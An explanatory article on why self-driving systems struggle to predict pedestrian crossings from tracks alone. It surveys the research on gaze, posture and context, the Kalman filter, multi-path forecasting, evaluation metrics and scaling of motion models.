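# Context-Dependent Inference in Autonomous Driving: Why Posture, Gaze and Activity Are Hard to Model

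## What a driving system tracks and what a driver infers

A self-driving car has to forecast what the people around it will do over the next few seconds, because it must choose its speed and path before they act. Its software bases that forecast largely on the position, speed and direction of each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. Human drivers use this information too, but they also consider a person's posture, gaze, activity and surroundings. Researchers have tried for years to give driving systems some of this ability, but it has proved hard, partly because the same cue means different things in different places.

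Two people are standing still at a kerb on a city street, a couple of metres apart and both half a metre from the road. One is next to a bus stop with her head bent over a phone. The other leans forward and turns his head towards the oncoming cars. A driver approaching them would probably ease off the accelerator for the man and not for the woman. The bus stop gives her a reason to stand there other than crossing, and someone reading a phone is not looking for a gap in the traffic. A careful driver would still keep an eye on her, because if she did step out, she might not look first. Ram Vasudevan, a mechanical engineer at the University of Michigan, made this last point in Axios' *Another challenge for self-driving cars*: "If a pedestrian is playing with their phone, you know they're distracted."

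The car records much less about the two people. A *kinematic state* is a road user's position, speed, heading and size at one moment, and a *track* is the sequence of kinematic states that the system links to one road user over time. Here each track repeats one position with a speed of zero. The tracks differ only by the couple of metres between the two people, so any forecast that uses only the tracks must be the same for both.

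Models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car are known to do worse when the pedestrian is standing than when the pedestrian is walking. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024), the best model tested had a mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 for walking pedestrians and 0.82 for standing ones.

### From sensors to steering

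The classical driving system is a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, date the dominance of this design to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless vehicle race organised by the US military's research agency. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the modules in turn, and the two people at the kerb help illustrate what each one does.

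**Sensors.** Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar uses laser light to measure distance and produces a three-dimensional point cloud, while radar measures range and velocity and keeps working in bad weather. Satellite positioning and an inertial unit measure the car's location and movement. The raw data still includes cues such as a person's phone, forward lean or turned head, provided the camera has enough pixels on each person.

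Perception software turns sensor data into a description of the scene. A detector finds each object and typically outputs a bounding box and a class label, in this case two boxes marked "pedestrian". Kapse points out that this output omits scene context that could help later decisions. Other perception software finds the lanes.

A detector treats each frame separately, so a tracker has to establish that the box in this frame and the box in the last one belong to the same person. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, defines multi-object tracking as assigning a consistent identifier to each detected object over time. Kapse describes a simple tracker, SORT, that combines two old techniques. A Kalman filter extrapolates every existing box to the new frame. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the extrapolated boxes with the newly detected ones to minimize the total mismatch,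 and the filter uses each pair to correct its estimate of position and speed. Tracking produces the *object list*, the set of labelled, tracked boxes that perception commonly passes on.

A prediction model takes the tracks, usually together with a map, and forecasts each road user's path. Wang and colleagues define the task as estimating a probability distribution over future states from observations of the last few seconds. In Argoverse 2, a public dataset for this task, a model receives five seconds of past motion and forecasts the next six. Wang and colleagues' definition does not restrict the observations to motion, so a model could also use body poses or camera images, but most benchmarks supply clean past trajectories.

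The simplest predictor assumes constant velocity and calculates future position as present position plus velocity times elapsed time. Because both people have a velocity of zero, it forecasts that they will stay at the kerb indefinitely. A trained model can do better because it can learn how often people standing in such a spot set off. But if it had only tracks and a map that does not mark the bus stop, it would still have almost no information to distinguish the woman from the man.

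**Planning and control.** The planner receives the forecasts, the car's own location and the map. It chooses a route, then a manoeuvre (such as keeping or changing lanes), then a timed series of points for the car to follow. It is unlikely to slow the car for a person who is forecast to stay on the pavement. The controller converts the points into steering, throttle and braking. Every stage has to run quickly. Kapse cites a limit of 90 milliseconds for producing a control signal at 40 km/h, and the car travels a metre in that time.

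*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts classical systems, whose modules pass boxes and trajectories to one another, with newer systems whose parts learn jointly. Some of the newer systems map sensor data straight to driving commands. Others keep the modules but train them together and let them share learned features.

The robotaxi company Waymo uses something in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that produces objects, semantics and *embeddings*, which are learned lists of numbers that summarise sensor data without naming what it contains. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, handles complex scenes. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the encoder breaks the scene into dozens of separate objects, while the vision-language model processes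 the scene as a whole. According to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, the combined model's outputs include both forecasts for other road users and the car's own driving actions.

In a current system, information about the man's forward lean can therefore reach later stages of processing even if the object list leaves it out. Whether it does depends on what information training rewarded the network for keeping.

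### Cue, intention and action

A *contextual cue* is anything other than the track that bears on what a road user will do, such as posture, gaze, activity or place. Wang and colleagues give a longer list of what influences a person's motion, including gestures, the task in hand, personality, the behaviour of others nearby, and the layout and rules of the street.

A cue may be evidence of either of two things with similar names, *crossing intention* and *crossing action*. Crossing intention is a pedestrian's aim to cross the road. It is a state of mind, so nobody can observe it directly, and the pedestrian may never act on it. Crossing action is the observable act of stepping into the road and walking across. Rasouli and Kotseruba complain that researchers mix the two up. The labels "intention prediction" and "action prediction" are about equally common in the literature, but with few exceptions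 both refer to predicting the action.

In their example, someone who wants to reach a shop across the street will use a signalled crossing, or look for a safe gap in traffic if the nearest crossing is too far away. Lights and traffic affect whether and when the person steps out, but not the goal of reaching the shop.

The two come apart often. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *PIE*, filmed pedestrians from a car in Toronto and asked people who watched short clips whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* gives the totals for 1,842 pedestrians:

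| Viewers' judgement | Crossed | Did not cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted to cross | 519 | 894 |
| Did not want to cross | 429 in total, almost none of whom crossed | |

By these figures, 63 percent of the people who seemed to want to cross did not do so. That overstates the number who gave up, since "crossed" here means crossed in front of the filming car, and some may have let it pass first. The PIE paper, whose totals differ slightly from these, reports only two pedestrians who crossed when viewers had seen no intention to. An apparent wish to cross is therefore nearly necessary for crossing but far from sufficient.

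Motion can also mislead by suggesting a crossing that the person does not intend. Rasouli and colleagues describe a person at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. For a second or so the track looks like the start of a crossing, and a trajectory-based method might classify it as one, though the person is only waiting for the bus.

### How much a glance is worth

Bayes' rule gives the driver's reasoning an exact form. Let the question be whether a person will step out within the next few seconds. Then:

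*posterior odds of crossing = prior odds of crossing × likelihood ratio of the cue*

The prior odds are the chance that the person crosses divided by the chance that they do not, before accounting for the cue. The likelihood ratio is the share of people about to cross who show the cue, divided by the share of everyone else who shows it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of crossing, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

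The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5 percent of the people standing at an ordinary stretch of kerb are about to cross, and that 80 percent of them look towards traffic, compared with 20 percent of the others. Out of 100 people, 4 of the 5 who are about to cross look towards traffic, and so do 19 of the other 95. The probability that someone who looks is about to cross is therefore 4/23, or about 17 percent. In terms of odds, the look has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds of crossing from 1:19 to 4:19.

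People at a bus stop look up the road for the bus. If 75 percent of those staying put do this, they look about as often as people who are about to cross, and the glance is almost no help in predicting who will cross.

| Setting (illustrative) | Prior | Look, if about to cross | Look, if not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary kerb | 5% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
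| Bus stop | 5% | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 5.3% |
| Zebra crossing | 40% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 73% |

Context therefore affects the calculation in two ways. At the zebra crossing, it changes the prior, which is easier to handle because a map can record where the crossings are. At the bus stop, it changes how strongly a look towards traffic predicts crossing. A system that had learned a fixed likelihood ratio of 4 for "looks towards traffic" would estimate a 17 percent chance of crossing there, when the correct figure was about 5 percent. A car that acted on such estimates would brake for many people waiting for buses.

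Suppose the pedestrian also leans forward, a cue with a ratio of 3 when taken alone. Multiplying the odds by this ratio as well is valid only if leaning and looking are independent among people about to cross, and also among people who are not. The result would be odds of 12 to 19, or a probability of 39 percent. But someone who checks for traffic from the kerb probably leans out to do it. The more the two cues occur together, the less the second adds, and the closer the probability stays to 17 percent.

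Observations of real pedestrians give a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. In *Agreeing To Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) studied several hundred pedestrians in dashboard video, mostly from Ukraine and Canada. At crossings without signals, more than 90 percent of those who crossed looked at the approaching cars first. But in a third of the sequences without a crossing, the pedestrian was also waiting at the kerb and looking at the traffic. These shares imply a ratio of about 3 at most, and less if some of the other non-crossers also looked. Looking is probably a stronger cue on an ordinary street than in this sample, because the clips mostly show pedestrians who interacted with the driver or needed the driver's attention, and include few people who were just walking past and had less reason to look.

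What a missing look indicates also depends on context. Nobody in that data crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away. More than half of the crossings without a look happened when the car was over ten seconds away, a group that includes cases where the car was stopping. When the car is close, a missing look is therefore better evidence that the person will stay put than when it is far away. Relying heavily on this would be rash, because there were few crossings without a look and a mistake could do serious harm.

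Bus stops can confuse people too. In the PIE experiment, stops close to pedestrian crossings were one source of confusion, because viewers could not always tell someone waiting for a bus from someone waiting to cross. Such borderline cases made up only about 3 percent of the total, so people evidently resolve most of the ambiguity from whatever else is in view.

*Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (2020) describes an earlier system that combined head orientation with the pedestrian's distance from the kerb and from the car at the expected point of collision. The system used a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates its probabilities as new observations arrive. In such a model, a turned head can count for more at the kerb than ten metres back. But the model would need a separate variable for the bus stop and for every other feature of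 a street that changes what a turned head means.

A car faces several difficulties whether it does this calculation explicitly or implicitly in a trained network. It has to measure the cue from a moving vehicle, often at a distance. The measurement then has to reach the part of the system that makes the forecast, and a list of bounding boxes has no obvious place for it. The model has to learn what the cue means in each kind of setting, including settings that are rare in the training data. For intention, the training labels have to describe something that nobody can see. The system also has to produce the forecast while there is still time to brake.

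## What people read in a pedestrian before the pedestrian moves

Sabrina Schmidt and Berthold Färber, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, wanted to build a system that would warn drivers when a pedestrian was about to step out. To learn which signs to look for, they and a colleague began in 2008 by showing viewers videos of natural traffic scenes and asking which cues they had used to judge what the pedestrian would do. Theisen, Bergen and colleagues report in *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* that three quarters of the comments concerned the pedestrian and only 16 percent mentioned the traffic. Head movements made up 28 percent of all comments, ahead of walking (24 percent) and movements of the legs and feet (10 percent).

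A tally like this records which cues people believe they rely on, and they can be wrong. Hiding a cue and checking whether their judgements get worse is more informative. Schmidt and Färber (2009) did this in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, using another set of street videos and asking viewers whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. Some clips were complete, while others hid the pedestrian's head, the legs, the surrounding traffic or the whole body. Hiding the whole body left "only position visible", according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Assistance Systems to Recognize the Behavioral Intention of other Road Users*. Viewers made significantly more mistakes only when the whole body was hidden.

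Those viewers had roughly the information a tracker supplies, and they judged less well than usual. People must therefore get something from a pedestrian's body that they cannot get from the pedestrian's path.

Yet no single part of the body was essential. Viewers mentioned the head more than anything else in 2008, but hiding it did not significantly worsen their judgements, probably because the cues overlap. Someone about to step out turns, leans and shifts weight at nearly the same time, so the torso and legs provide much of the same information as the head. A driving system may therefore still be able to predict what a pedestrian will do when a parked car hides their legs.

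The head may still provide useful cues. The increase in errors may have been too small for the experiment to detect. The question also concerned the next moment, and by then the legs and torso of someone about to cross may already be moving. A head turn could matter more a few seconds earlier.

Hiding the traffic made no significant difference either, even though pedestrians pay attention to it. In another experiment in the same paper, people deciding whether to cross in front of a car or behind it relied more on its distance than on the time it would take to arrive. Theisen and colleagues similarly found that, for the same arrival time, participants were more likely to cross in front of a faster car, which starts further away. Perhaps viewers could manage without seeing the traffic because the pedestrian had already taken it into account, and the decision was visible in the pedestrian's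 movements.

### Head turns and walking speed

In 2025 Theisen and colleagues measured when a pedestrian's decision to cross first shows. They put 36 people aged 19 to 46 on an omnidirectional treadmill, which lets a person walk in any direction while staying in roughly the same place. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and walked down an alley between houses to a two-lane road, crossed it and carried on to the next, 40 roads in all. Real pedestrians often decide on the way to the kerb and do not stop there, but most earlier laboratory studies started people from a standstill at the kerb.

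Four of the 40 roads were empty. On each of the others a single car approached, equally often from the left and from the right, at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h. It set off when the walker passed an invisible line 5.5 metres from the kerb. Cars from the left were then 11, 13 or 15 seconds away. Cars from the right were 14, 16 or 18 seconds away, because walkers needed about three seconds to clear the nearer lane. Walkers spent five to six seconds of that time reaching the kerb. The car had no driver and never reacted to the walker.

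The researchers excluded four people. Two never crossed ahead of the car and one always did, so there was nothing to predict for them. A technical fault had probably corrupted the fourth person's walking speed data. Of the remaining 1,152 encounters with a car, the researchers dropped 15 from the main comparison of walking speeds because of tracking errors.

They then tested how well two numbers separated the trials in which a person crossed ahead of the car from those in which the same person waited. The numbers were average walking speed and the average rate at which the head turned, in either direction. They measured the separation by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen crossing trial has a higher value than a randomly chosen waiting trial, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

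| Time since the walker passed the line | Head turning | Walking speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 s | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1–2 s | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0–3 s | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 5–6 s | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Head turning is a slightly better predictor than walking speed for the first three seconds, but neither is reliable that early. Walking speed becomes the better predictor between three and four seconds, about two metres from the kerb, when people who intend to wait are slowing down. The 0.99 for walking speed overstates how well it predicts, because people who crossed stepped off the kerb after about 5.5 seconds on average, and by then their speed mostly reflects a crossing already under way. A better forecast would help in the 2.5 seconds between the three-second mark and that step, when a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres.

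A look away from the car distinguished people who crossed from people who waited. After spotting the car, those who crossed turned to check the other side at up to 80 to 100 degrees per second. Those who waited reached about half that speed, started half a second to a second later, and mostly kept watching the car. Theisen and colleagues think the people who crossed had already decided to do so when they checked the other side. Many of them then glanced back at the car before stepping off, which might be a last safety check or an attempt at eye contact.

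A head turned towards the car is ambiguous in a single frame, because the pedestrian could be waiting for the car to pass or making a last check before crossing. The sequence of looks is more informative, but it is also briefly ambiguous when the pedestrian first looks the wrong way. In trials where this happened, people turned their heads about 120 degrees to find the car whether or not they later crossed ahead of it, and the two groups differed only afterwards.

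It is unclear how far these findings apply to a real street. Participants walked at 0.95 metres per second, while pedestrians crossing real roads usually walk at 1.2 to 1.6. They also took about twice as long to stop as pedestrians do in traffic, because the treadmill carried them back to the middle. The researchers think this affected only pronounced braking, but it could have made walking speed look like a weaker early cue than it is. The virtual street also had no shop windows or other people to turn and look at. When the researchers varied how strongly they smoothed the head data, head turning stayed ahead of walking speed during the approach, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

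The result is also difficult to use in a car. Theisen and colleagues calculated each area separately for each participant and then averaged them, so they compared people only with themselves. A car has no such baseline for a stranger, so it cannot determine whether a quick turn of the head is unusual for that person. Some people probably look around more than others, whatever they intend to do.

### How early the signs appear

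An earlier experiment detected crossings further in advance. Kloeden and colleagues (2014) fitted motion sensors to the heads of pedestrians walking along a pavement parallel to the road. Theisen and colleagues report that changes in head direction revealed that someone was going to cross an average of 3.8 seconds before the person veered more than 20 degrees from a straight line. Steinhoff and Göhring, in *Pedestrian Head and Body Pose Estimation with CNN*, describe these extra head movements as protective behaviour. Kloeden and colleagues also studied people who approached the road head-on and then stopped. These people stopped looking both ways and fixed their eyes on the approaching vehicle, much as the waiting participants did on the treadmill.

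The rest of the body gives much shorter notice when a person starts from a standstill. Kalantarov, Riemer and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Pedestrians’ road crossing decisions and body parts’ movements*, attached 19 reflective markers to each of 20 students, who watched simulated traffic from a kerb and walked across a 3.6-metre lane when they thought it was safe. Cameras recorded the markers 120 times a second. The head and shoulder moved first, on average 0.86 seconds before the ankle lifted for the first step. The elbow, wrist and hip followed at 0.58 seconds and the knee at 0.35. Half the students were under time pressure, and their heads and shoulders started slightly earlier, at 0.97 seconds. People also started earlier after a long wait.

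These are averages, and the standard deviation for the head and shoulder was about half a second, so some people gave hardly any warning. Kalantarov and colleagues also worked backwards from crossings that had taken place, so their timings don't show how often people lean forward and then stay where they are. Calculating a likelihood ratio for a lean would require that figure.

The difference between 0.86 and 3.8 seconds matters because a surprised driver needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 30 km/h and 3.4 seconds from 70 km/h, according to calculations in *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026). The lean is some help, since a pedestrian who has just lifted a foot still needs a moment to get into the car's path, but a driver who waits for it has little margin. Head turns can come early enough for gentle braking, but people also turn their heads for many other reasons.

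Vinkestijn and You also provide the best evidence of how useful such cues are on a real street. They counted how many pedestrians in the PIE recordings from Toronto showed each behaviour four seconds before the event, separately for those who crossed and those who did not.

| Four seconds before the event | Crossed | Did not cross | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
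| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% | 0.5 |

About 28 percent of the pedestrians in PIE crossed in front of the filming car. From that base rate, a head turned to the road raises the probability of crossing to about 44 percent, and a head turned elsewhere lowers it to about 14 percent. Movement towards the road raises it only to 33 percent. Pedestrians who crossed and those who did not began to differ in movement in the last two seconds. The order of the cues matches that in the treadmill experiment, but these pedestrians were in real traffic and did not know of any experiment.

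A ratio of 2 is still modest, perhaps partly because the non-crossers include the many PIE pedestrians who seemed to want to cross but did not, and who also had good reason to watch the road.

The row for standing still shows that speed has some predictive value four seconds ahead. Pedestrians who were standing at that point were less likely to cross, and a tracker can detect standing without seeing a face. But a third of those who did cross were also standing then, so their tracks gave no direction of movement.

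### Where observers go wrong

Human intuition is easy to overrate, since tests of whether people can read intentions from movement alone, usually with simple actions at a table, have had mixed results. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) filmed actors reaching for a cup either to drink from it or to move it. They stopped each video just before the cup left the table and asked viewers which the actor would do. In the first experiment, with 30 viewers, the median score was 50.8 percent, barely above guessing. A second experiment, with 50 viewers, gave strong evidence that people could not tell the two intentions apart. In the earlier work reviewed in the paper, viewers had succeeded only with a selection of the most typical movements.

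People did better in a task that involved walking. In *Online prediction of others' actions*, Stapel, Hunnius and Bekkering (2012) showed 18 students videos of an actor who took a few steps and then crawled, either under a table or beside it. In half of the videos the actor was heading for a ball. The video paused mid-step, and the students had to say whether the actor would start crawling or take another step. They were right 73 percent of the time when the actor was about to go under the table for the ball, and only 55 to 57 percent in the other conditions. In a later experiment the researchers hid the ball, and accuracy in the best condition was still 74 percent. The viewers must have relied largely on the actor's movements, which were apparently easier to read when the actor had a definite target and had to duck to reach it.

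That may help reconcile the two results. Surroundings that restrict what a person can do also shape how the person moves, and a kerb with traffic beyond it restricts a person more than a cup on an empty table does. Rutkowska and colleagues also hid their actors' eyes with hats, which removed the cue that seems to appear earliest in pedestrians. Neither experiment involved traffic, though, and even 73 percent accuracy would be poor for a driver.

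Cyclists' turns are also hard to predict, according to Mindwise's *Do we ‘know’ what other cyclists are about to do?*. In an online survey, participants watched a video of a cyclist ahead of them and predicted which way the cyclist would go.

People can misjudge pedestrians and still predict their behavior better than software does. In 2013 Keller and Gavrila found that human observers were better than algorithms at predicting, well in advance, whether a pedestrian would cross. Researchers still cite the result, but it applies to the methods of that time, such as Kalman filters, and doesn't show what current systems can do.

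*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) makes a much newer comparison, using dashcam footage collected at night in six cities. Each of its 115 clips shows the two seconds before a pedestrian either stepped into the road or did not. Five people with driving licences and two general-purpose AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged every clip. The last row of the table is a simple baseline that always answers "no", which is right in 72 percent of cases because only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed.

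| | Accuracy | Predicted crossings that happened | Crossings predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five people (average) | 88% | 76% | 86% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 62% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 35% | 53% |
| Always "no" | 72% | none predicted | 0% |

The five people clearly did better than the models. Gemini did worse than the baseline, and ChatGPT beat the baseline by only seven points. But a driver who judged as these people did would miss one crossing in seven and brake for many pedestrians who stayed on the pavement.

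The comparison is less conclusive than it seems. The sample is small, a single person labelled the crossings, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Neither tested model was built for this task. Takken and You cite accuracies of 89 and 93 percent for a specialised model on two mostly daytime datasets, but they did not run it on their own clips, so these figures don't show whether it would beat the five drivers. The clips also cover only the final two seconds, when a pedestrian's movement is already a strong cue. A fair test of what people can infer from a glance or a posture would have to stop the video three or four seconds before the event.

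Some individual clips are more instructive than the averages. In New York, a lamppost briefly hid a badly lit pedestrian. All five people kept track of the pedestrian and correctly predicted a crossing, while Gemini got it wrong. In Buenos Aires, someone came out quickly from behind a large object, heading for the road, and stopped at the last moment. All five people expected a crossing, but both models correctly predicted none. In Madrid, a man stood motionless at the side of the road, and neither the people nor the models expected him to cross. He was waiting for a traffic light that was not visible on camera, and he crossed when it turned green.

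## Forecasting from position, speed and heading

A tracker would also have failed to predict what the man in Madrid did, since he had no speed to extrapolate. Motion is much more useful for predicting people who are already walking, because most of them will have nearly the same speed and heading a few seconds later. Driving systems use this with methods that range from a one-line formula to neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

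### Constant velocity and the Kalman filter

In symbols, the constant-velocity model is:

*p(t + τ) = p(t) + v(t) × τ*

Here *p(t)* is a road user's current position, *v(t)* is their current velocity and *τ* is the number of seconds ahead. The calculation runs separately for each axis of the map. Someone walking due east at 1.4 metres per second will be 4.2 metres further east in three seconds and no further north. The formula is still in use, for example in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which applies it to people walking in straight lines near a mobile robot.

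The system first has to estimate the velocity. The crudest method divides the distance between the last two measured positions by the time elapsed. This magnifies small errors. If the two measurements are 0.1 seconds apart and each is off by 5 centimetres in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 1 metre per second.

The tracker's Kalman filter reduces this problem by combining many measurements and weighting each by its reliability. It keeps a running estimate of position and velocity, with variances that measure the estimate's uncertainty. It performs two steps for every frame.

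In the **predict** step, the filter moves the position forward with the constant-velocity formula. It increases the variance because the person may have sped up, slowed down or turned since the last frame.

**Update.** When a new measurement arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. For position alone, the rule is:

*new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)*

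*P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a walker is 5.00 metres along the pavement, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the detector measures 5.20 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 0.01 and 0.04, so *K* is 0.2 and the new estimate is 5.04 metres. The full filter also raises its estimate of the walker's speed a little, since someone further along than expected has probably been walking faster.

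To forecast several seconds ahead, the system repeats the predict step without updates, and the uncertainty grows. A speed error of 0.2 metres per second becomes a position error of 0.6 metres after three seconds, even if the person never changes pace.

Engineers choose how much variance the filter adds at each predict step. Adding only a little keeps the estimate smooth but makes it lag when someone stops abruptly. Adding more reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier. Some of the delay in detecting that a pedestrian is slowing down therefore comes from the filter.

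### Forecasting several paths

A single straight line can't represent someone who may either wait or cross, so learned forecasters return several possible paths. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The model receives the recent track and type of every road user, and a map made of line segments labelled with the traffic rules. An encoder network condenses all this into embeddings. A decoder network then produces a fixed number of paths, called modes, for each road user and gives each path a confidence score. Some models, including Waymo's, also receive the state of the traffic lights. For a pedestrian near a kerb, the output might be a path that stops at the kerb with a score of 0.7 and a path across the road with a score of 0.3.

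These scores are not always probabilities. Zhou and colleagues do not require them to add up to 1, because they consider the ranking enough for planning. A planner that treated a score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance of crossing could be badly wrong.

Training such a model is hard because each recording contains only one of several possible futures. The common solution is to compare all the modes with what happened and correct mainly the closest one, so the others can still cover other possibilities. But the model often produces several near copies of the same path, with similar scores. Zhou and colleagues make each mode depend on the ones before it, so that later modes can cover what earlier ones missed. A version of their model won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting how road users interact.

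### minADE and minFDE

Researchers usually score forecasts by their distance from the true path. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between the forecast and true positions over all the time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. When a model returns several paths, *minADE* and *minFDE* count only the path with the smallest error:

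*minADE = the smallest value, over all forecast paths, of (1/T) × the sum of the distances at steps 1 to T*

Suppose a pedestrian walks two metres to a kerb at one metre per second and stops there. A model predicts two paths, one that continues across the road and one that stops half a metre short of the kerb. The table gives the distance walked, in metres.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
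| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True path | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Forecast A: crosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Forecast B: stops | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The minADE is 0.375 metres and the minFDE is 0.5 metres, both from forecast B. They would be the same if the model had given forecast A 90 percent confidence, although a car would then probably brake for someone who was about to stop. An average of the two ADEs weighted by confidence would differ. It is 0.71 metres if the model gives A 90 percent confidence, and 0.41 metres if it gives B 90 percent.

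The number of paths also matters, because a model that predicts more paths is more likely to include one close to the pedestrian's actual path. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) note in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* that some older benchmarks allow 20 paths and Argoverse allows six. They point out that extra paths can do harm in a real car. If one unlikely path wrongly takes a pedestrian off the pavement and across the road, the car may react to it.

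### Why a straight line is hard to beat

In the late 2010s, many researchers built neural networks to predict how pedestrians move, often with components for how people avoid one another. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues compared several of these networks with a constant velocity model. They used two standard datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five places, such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each model received 3.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds.

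The constant-velocity model had an average FDE of 0.83 metres, compared with 0.91 metres for the best neural network that predicted a single path. With random variation added to its direction, it also did best among models allowed 20 predictions.

One reason Schöller and colleagues found was that the networks had learned the layout of the places in their training data. In most of the recordings people walked left to right across the scene, but outside a hotel they mostly walked up and down. A simple network had an ADE of 1.59 metres at the hotel, compared with 0.27 for constant velocity. When the researchers gave the network movements instead of absolute positions and rotated the training paths at random, its error there fell to 0.30.

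Networks that received only the latest movement did as well as networks that received the whole 3.2 seconds of motion history. Even adding the true future paths of the 12 nearest neighbours did not improve the forecasts. People in these recordings mostly kept walking at the same speed and in the same direction, so the latest velocity contained nearly everything useful in the track.

However, an average can hide the cases that matter most for driving. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second and then stops suddenly will be 6.7 metres from the constant-velocity forecast 4.8 seconds later. If three people in a hundred did this, they would add only 0.2 metres to the average FDE. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, similarly concluded that constant velocity is a good approximation in most cases, but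 that common pedestrian behaviour requires more information.

The recordings in the 2019 comparison also contained little traffic. Zabolotnii and colleagues tested four learned models on more than four hours of sensor data from a self-driving car in the centre of Tartu, Estonia, with real detection and tracking errors. When each model could return only one path, none beat constant velocity. With ten paths, the best model had a minFDE of 1.56 metres, about half the error of constant velocity, which still returned only one path. The researchers used models pretrained by others because their own data was too noisy for training. The test therefore shows how poorly these models transferred to a new city and a real car, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model trained for those conditions could perform.

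Models trained on pedestrians in traffic do better. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a small network that uses one second of motion, the nearest road users and the local map. They tested it on about 127,000 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse 2.

| Test, with one path per model | Forecast length | FDE, constant velocity | FDE, best learned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campuses and pedestrian zones (Schöller and colleagues) | 4.8 s | 0.83 m | 0.91 m |
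| Tartu (Zabolotnii and colleagues) | 4.8 s | 2.97 m | 3.28 m |
| Argoverse 2 (Uhlemann and colleagues) | 6 s | 1.78 m | 1.25 m |

The rows are not comparable because they differ in place, forecast length and tracking error. Within the Argoverse test, the map contributed most. Removing it raised the network's FDE by 20 centimetres, while removing the other road users raised it by only 4. This makes sense because kerbs and crossings influence where people walk next, and a straight-line forecast ignores them. Even with an average error of 1.25 metres, a forecast can place a pedestrian at the kerb when they will be in front of a car.

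### What more data and computing add

Waymo has tested how much a larger model and more training data improve forecasts when the inputs stay the same. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, gave their models the position, heading, velocity and box size of each road user over the past five seconds, along with the shape of the road and the states of the traffic lights. The models received no images or information about posture or gaze. They forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users together.

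The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million adjustable parameters, at seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

The main measure was cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is higher when the model gave a lower probability to what happened next. It fell steadily as computing increased, for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and minADE fell too. The best way to use ten times more computing was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times more examples. For the same amount of computing, the best forecaster was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which helps because it has to run quickly in a car. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also found that larger motion models improve if they have enough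 training data.

Wang and colleagues warn that better forecasts on benchmarks may not lead to better driving, because benchmarks usually test the forecaster separately from the planner. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted their models to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenarios. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Larger models failed less often. This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as benchmark scores, although the test partly measures resemblance to the human driver.

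The loss fell more slowly at the largest budgets, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that keeps falling. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect too little data, overlap between training examples, and the basic description of the scene that perception supplies, but their study can't separate these causes.

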